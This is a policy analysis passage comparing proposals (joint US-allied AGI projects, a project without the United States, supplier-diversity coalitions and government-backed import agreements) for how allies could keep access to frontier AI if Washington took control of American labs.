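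Governments could pay for this without making anyone use weaker tools every day. They could require essential services to keep an open model ready and practise switching to it, as hospitals test their emergency generators. Mistral would have paying customers, and the Danish hospital could keep using the best American model for as long as the US government allowed it.

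## Three proposals for assured access

European developers and open-weight models could soften the effects of an American cut-off. Three other proposals aim to make a cut-off less likely by giving partners a firmer claim on frontier AI. The first is for the United States to build advanced AI jointly with its allies. The second is for allied countries to build it together without the United States. The third is for governments to negotiate long-term agreements to import American models.

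Each proposal rests on a promise between governments. After a takeover, its value would depend on whether the promise bound later presidents and Congresses, what a member could do if another government broke it, and how soon the arrangement could start.

### A US-led project with allies inside it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted something close to a takeover in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the leading labs to merge more or less voluntarily by 2027 or 2028, probably in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars.

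Britain, Japan, South Korea and other close democratic allies would pool their resources with the United States, as Britain did under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Britain would contribute London-based Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their parts of the chip supply chain. A wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies, would get the peaceful benefits and a promise that the project would not use superintelligence to attack them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept limits on uses with military value.

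Aschenbrenner does not say who would hold the weights, but copies abroad seem unlikely because the chapter calls for data centres in the United States and security strict enough to stop Chinese spies. It also gives allies no way to enforce their share. The Quebec Agreement is a poor model for enforcement because it was secret and did not stop Congress from ending Britain's access in 1946. Aschenbrenner does expect Congress to be involved this time.

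In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's forecasts in May 2026. Most of the technology forecasts were right or on track, but the labs had not merged and no coordinated coalition of democracies had appeared.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) gives a fuller design, in which the United States would form a partnership with leading AI and chip companies and with allies such as Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and several EU countries. The allies would share costs that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and would supply chips, researchers and electricity. The data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them. Belfield thinks outright nationalisation is very unlikely, but the US government would make the final decisions, so the partnership would still be a takeover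 in the broad sense.

Belfield suggests two ways for members to use the finished model. The project could run it centrally and give users in every member country hosted access. Alternatively, it could send the weights to a licensed company or public body in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access there. Belfield compares the second method to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it. If Denmark had a licensee with its own chips, the Danish hospital could keep its service during a dispute with Washington, whereas hosted access would leave it as exposed as it is now. Hosted access seems the more likely offer, given how closely Washington has guarded the F-35's data files.

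Members could object to decisions or leave, but they would probably have no vote. Leaving would also become less useful as the project grew. The project would first order the next generation of chips in advance and train a pilot model. If that worked, it would build a larger cluster every year or two. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the project first, or only to the project, and private and national developers would join it. A country that left then would have few good chips of its own and no other frontier developer in the alliance to buy from. Allies would therefore have the most influence before they joined, when Washington still needed their money and chip factories.

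Opinions differ on how much the United States needs its allies. President Trump told Axios in the summer of 2026, "The problem we have is that we are leading everybody by a lot." But Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that the United States cannot match China's scale without its allies' markets and factories.

An existing American programme may indicate how a state-run project might treat even close allies. According to War on the Rocks, the US government's Genesis AI infrastructure lets American companies take part through cooperative research agreements. Britain and Australia had no equivalent route, although they are supposed to develop AI with the United States under AUKUS. The article proposes extending the same agreements to both countries.

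### A draft treaty with votes and kill switches

A draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give allies more formal power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The proposal is based on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies set up in 1964.

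The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries plus Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which matter to the chip supply chain. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 percent. Shareholders would vote in proportion to their shares, except companies, which would have no vote.

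The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or how to enforce the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need almost 15 percentage points from others, nearly as many as the other eight founders hold together. A summary of the plan adds that two-thirds of the founders must also agree, in which case any four of the nine could block a decision.

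The project would encrypt the weights and give each founder one part. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. According to the proposal, Washington might not accept this. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

These powers would let a wronged member hurt the others, but they would not keep its own services running. If Washington cut off Britain, Britain could shut down the data centres, but it could not run the model with only one part of the encrypted weights. Hospitals in Britain and the other member countries would then all be without service. The threat might deter Washington from cutting Britain off completely, but probably not from giving it a slower service or an older model.

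Members would also give up their main alternative. They could not train a model with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's approval, and they would have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not do much to automate AI research.

A treaty approved by the Senate would be firmer than Roosevelt's wartime promises to Britain, but Congress can override a treaty in American law with a later statute. Presidents have also withdrawn from treaties without asking Congress, as George W. Bush did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

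A joint project is also unlikely to be ready in time for a takeover in the next year or two. Belfield expects institutions of this kind to take years or decades to build. Forethought describes its draft as work in progress and does not plan to develop it, but thinks a detailed plan could be useful if some event suddenly changed the politics. A takeover might be such an event, although the allies would then be negotiating with a government that already controlled the labs.

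### The case against a single project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson raise a more basic objection in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Competing companies have a strong incentive to sell better products sooner, more widely and at lower prices. A single project would lack that incentive, so Hadshar and Davidson expect the rest of the world to get worse access to advanced AI. The project would also have no Western rival to expose its mistakes, and would be closer to the US government than several companies would be.

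The project could reduce these problems by limiting itself to the first stage of training and to safety tests, then sharing models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. The Danish hospital could then choose among sellers, though all of them would depend on the same source. Hadshar and Davidson point out that officials could reverse such rules, whereas a company that stops serving its customers loses them to a competitor.

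Security is the best argument for a single project. One project would have fewer systems to defend and could count on the government's full help, but spies would also try harder to break into it. Hadshar and Davidson believe the government could protect several projects well enough, though they admit they may be wrong. They call the whole question very unclear and tentatively conclude that a single project would probably do more harm than good. Allied membership would partly address their worry about concentrated power but do little to restore competition.

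### A project without the United States

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's blueprint would avoid dependence on American promises by leaving the United States out. Abecassis and colleagues address it to "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and some computing power that cannot stay at the frontier alone. They list no members. Their examples are mostly European, but the contributors also include people from Canada, South Korea and India.

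They argue that the members already have much of what the project needs. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 work in or originally came from countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who now work for American labs, so the project would have to persuade many of them to move. Members would also share the cost of expert-labeled training data, which is among the most expensive data to obtain.

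Running a model costs more as more people use it, but the cost of training it does not depend on the number of users, so several countries can share one training run. Abecassis and colleagues project these costs:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

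Staying at the frontier would cost considerably more. These figures are for one run and one cluster, and a leading lab may need several in a year. The cluster projection also looks low already, because Epoch AI expects Stargate UAE alone to cost nearly twice the 2028 figure.

The blueprint proposes a few core research sites. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff, and could receive rights to the models in proportion to their contributions. Governments would supervise the project, but its managers would run it day to day, because earlier joint projects lost time waiting for every member to agree. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them.

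After a takeover, the US government could not switch off a model that the partners owned and ran on their own chips by giving orders to an American lab. But Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that the plan assumes continued access to advanced chips, many of them American, so a chip embargo would hurt the project as much as it would hurt Europe now.

The members would also have to trust one another. A country that hosted the main cluster might put its own users first in a shortage, as Italy did with vaccines. The blueprint responds that governments with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model. That difficulty may protect members from a joint decision to exclude one of them, but not from a host government acting alone. Each member could protect itself better by keeping a copy of the weights and enough chips to run the model.

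Leicht doubts that any such project could catch up. The United States is ahead in money, energy, chips and talent, and its data centres opening in 2026 are far larger than those that produced its current lead. The most ambitious plans elsewhere aim for the capacity the United States had a year earlier. Leicht also expects large labs to have the advantage in finding a cheaper method, because they can run more experiments and have repeatedly found new methods.

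Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership could do well without leading. It could concentrate on research that does not need the largest clusters and on reliability, which they think banks, hospitals and other cautious buyers would pay for. Mistral's results with very little hardware give this argument some support, and a partnership could buy many more chips. The partnership might well produce a jointly owned model some months behind the frontier, which would be a useful fallback but less than the blueprint promises.

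The timetable has slipped too. The blueprint depended on having five European gigafactories, each with more than 100,000 chips, by 2027. The EU did not invite bids until July 2026, and the first sites should open around mid-2028.

### Keeping a choice between suppliers

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, published in September 2026, three months after the Fable 5 order, has a more modest aim. It argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others should build enough capacity to switch suppliers, without trying to match the United States or China. They would share the largest training runs, some computing power and carefully protected data. Each country would control its own applications and keep using American services and Chinese open-weight models where these were safe and cheap.

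Brookings would begin with hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and factories. Buyers in these sectors care about who controls a system as well as how capable it is, and American companies are less established in industrial AI than in chatbots. Chinese companies are already strong in robotics, so the partners could not beat them on price.

This approach would work better after a takeover than competition between American developers, because it adds suppliers that the US government doesn't control. To use one, a hospital would need software that also works with a European, Japanese or Chinese model, and the supplier would need enough chips to take on another customer.

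Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars over several years and acknowledges that the likeliest public funds could provide only tens of billions. It proposes covering part of the gap through public purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and construction a year. Committing 1 percent of that to shared AI projects would provide €20 billion a year, twice the public money planned for the gigafactories. Companies could borrow against firm orders, as Airbus did with its first aircraft. Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud computing, had no such orders and no company responsible for delivering a product, and it never produced a rival to the American clouds.

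Members could use the shared computers and models only while they contributed and kept their markets open to each other's suppliers. Large decisions would need more than a simple majority but not unanimity, so no single country could block them. A country that broke its promises would lose something of value, a more practical penalty than a lawsuit between governments.

Washington might try to stop the coalition from forming. Brookings expects US officials to consider tighter chip licences, new conditions in cloud contracts and pressure through military alliances. In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to 35 governments. The draft treats membership of Pax Silica as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover a project by Japan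 and Europe. It is not publicly known whether officials sent the letter.

The coalition could start small, with a few governments and companies investing in Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry. But Noetra doesn't expect to have its first major model until around fiscal year 2028, or one designed for robots until around 2030. Its planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the coalition would need to stockpile chips as well as sign agreements.

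### Import agreements backed by governments

Importing American models is the quickest of the three approaches, because the models already exist. Leicht and three co-authors made the American case for it in the Foundation for American Innovation's *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026). They want Washington to focus on treaty allies and on important undecided countries in the Global South. Officials would help American companies assemble joint offers, persuade foreign governments to buy them and finance projects that private lenders consider too risky. The United States would gain customers before China could offer a good alternative.

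Leicht's companion essay proposes that a government, as a buyer, sign a framework agreement with a developer. The agreement would cover the models that its ministries use and set minimum terms for private customers such as hospitals. Ordinary subscriptions offer too little protection, because young companies often change their prices and products and a single customer has little power to object.

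Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, suggests adding a commitment not to disrupt service, rules for when the supplier may suspend it, and a practical right to leave and take one's work elsewhere. The table combines the two sets of suggestions. The last column is an inference about a takeover of all the leading American labs.

| Danger | Terms to negotiate | Value after a takeover |
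|---|---|---|
| Higher prices or weaker models | Data-centre deals that do not tie the buyer to one developer, and the right to move data and software to another | Low, unless a foreign model is good enough |
| Squeezed supply | Computing from several providers and countries, with some at home | Moderate, if the buyer controls the chips at home |
| Cut-off | Clear rules for suspension, and secure local data centres with contracts for essential government use | High for services that already hold the weights, low for the rest |

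A suspension rule might give the Danish hospital ninety days' notice, for example, which would be enough time to test another model and retrain staff. Anthropic's customers got no notice in June. But Washington has a good reason to resist an unconditional guarantee, because officials would want to stop supply the same day if a partner let a dangerous model leak to a hostile state. A workable agreement could allow immediate suspension for a short list of security emergencies and require notice for everything else, including trade disputes.

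The US government has begun to promote such exports, but without these protections. The Commerce Department opened applications for its American AI Exports Program in April 2026, according to CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026). Groups of American companies can apply to sell packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and those selected can receive financing, diplomatic help and preferential export licensing. By July the department had received 78 applications. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) reports that officials said this was more than they expected, while former Commerce officials had expected far more.

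Partner countries' own AI companies could also join. The Atlantic Council describes a plan to integrate them with American technology, which might give a Danish or Indian developer new business but would also tie it more closely to American suppliers. The Institute for Progress's *America's AI Exports Program* recommends favouring packages with data centres in the buyer's country when sovereignty is a concern. It also warns against building more than a country needs, citing a one-gigawatt project by Microsoft and G42 in Kenya that has reportedly stalled.

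Chavez found in February that the White House had offered partners control over how they set up and used American AI, but no guarantee of uninterrupted access. Many governments were already looking for alternatives. Chavez counted nearly 130 government-backed sovereign AI projects in more than 50 countries in January 2026, up from about 40 projects in 30 countries in late 2024. This growth gives Washington a commercial reason to offer better terms, but the June order made them worse. Talks about trusted partners at the G7 summit that month did not produce a guarantee either.

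### The US-UK technology deal

Leicht says the Technology Prosperity Deal between the United States and Britain is perhaps the closest existing example of a good import agreement. The two governments signed it on 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. American companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI announced £31 billion of investment in Britain at the same time, mostly in AI infrastructure.

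The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* gives Britain little to rely on. It creates no legal obligations and commits neither government to spend money. The two countries intend to promote exports of chips, data centres and models, but the memorandum does not entitle Britain to any particular model. Either side can end the deal by written notice, which takes effect after 180 days unless they agree on another date.

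The United States could pause the deal without giving notice because, under another clause, it takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement. The United States did so in December 2025, three months after the signing, over Britain's digital regulation and food standards, according to Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025). News Central's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, cited the section that contains this clause and asked for progress on trade. Britain could not complain of a breach because it had accepted the condition.

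Talks restarted in February 2026. Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, found that the revival was still partial in late October. The two sides still disagreed over Britain's tax on digital companies and its online safety rules, and Washington was threatening 100 percent tariffs on countries that introduced such taxes. The US complaints about the tax are understandable, since it falls largely on American firms. But a hospital that relied on the deal for its AI service would have depended on the outcome of a dispute it had no part in.

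The memorandum also provides for the two countries' AI testing institutes to study the most advanced models together, but a year later the White House still asked that unreleased models be kept from the British institute.

A firmer agreement would separate AI supply from other trade disputes and have Congress's approval, as Britain's 1958 nuclear agreement in effect had. Congress could write the permitted reasons for suspension into law and require notice in all other cases. A later Congress could repeal the law, but until then a president would need a security reason to suspend supply and could not do so over a dispute about food standards.
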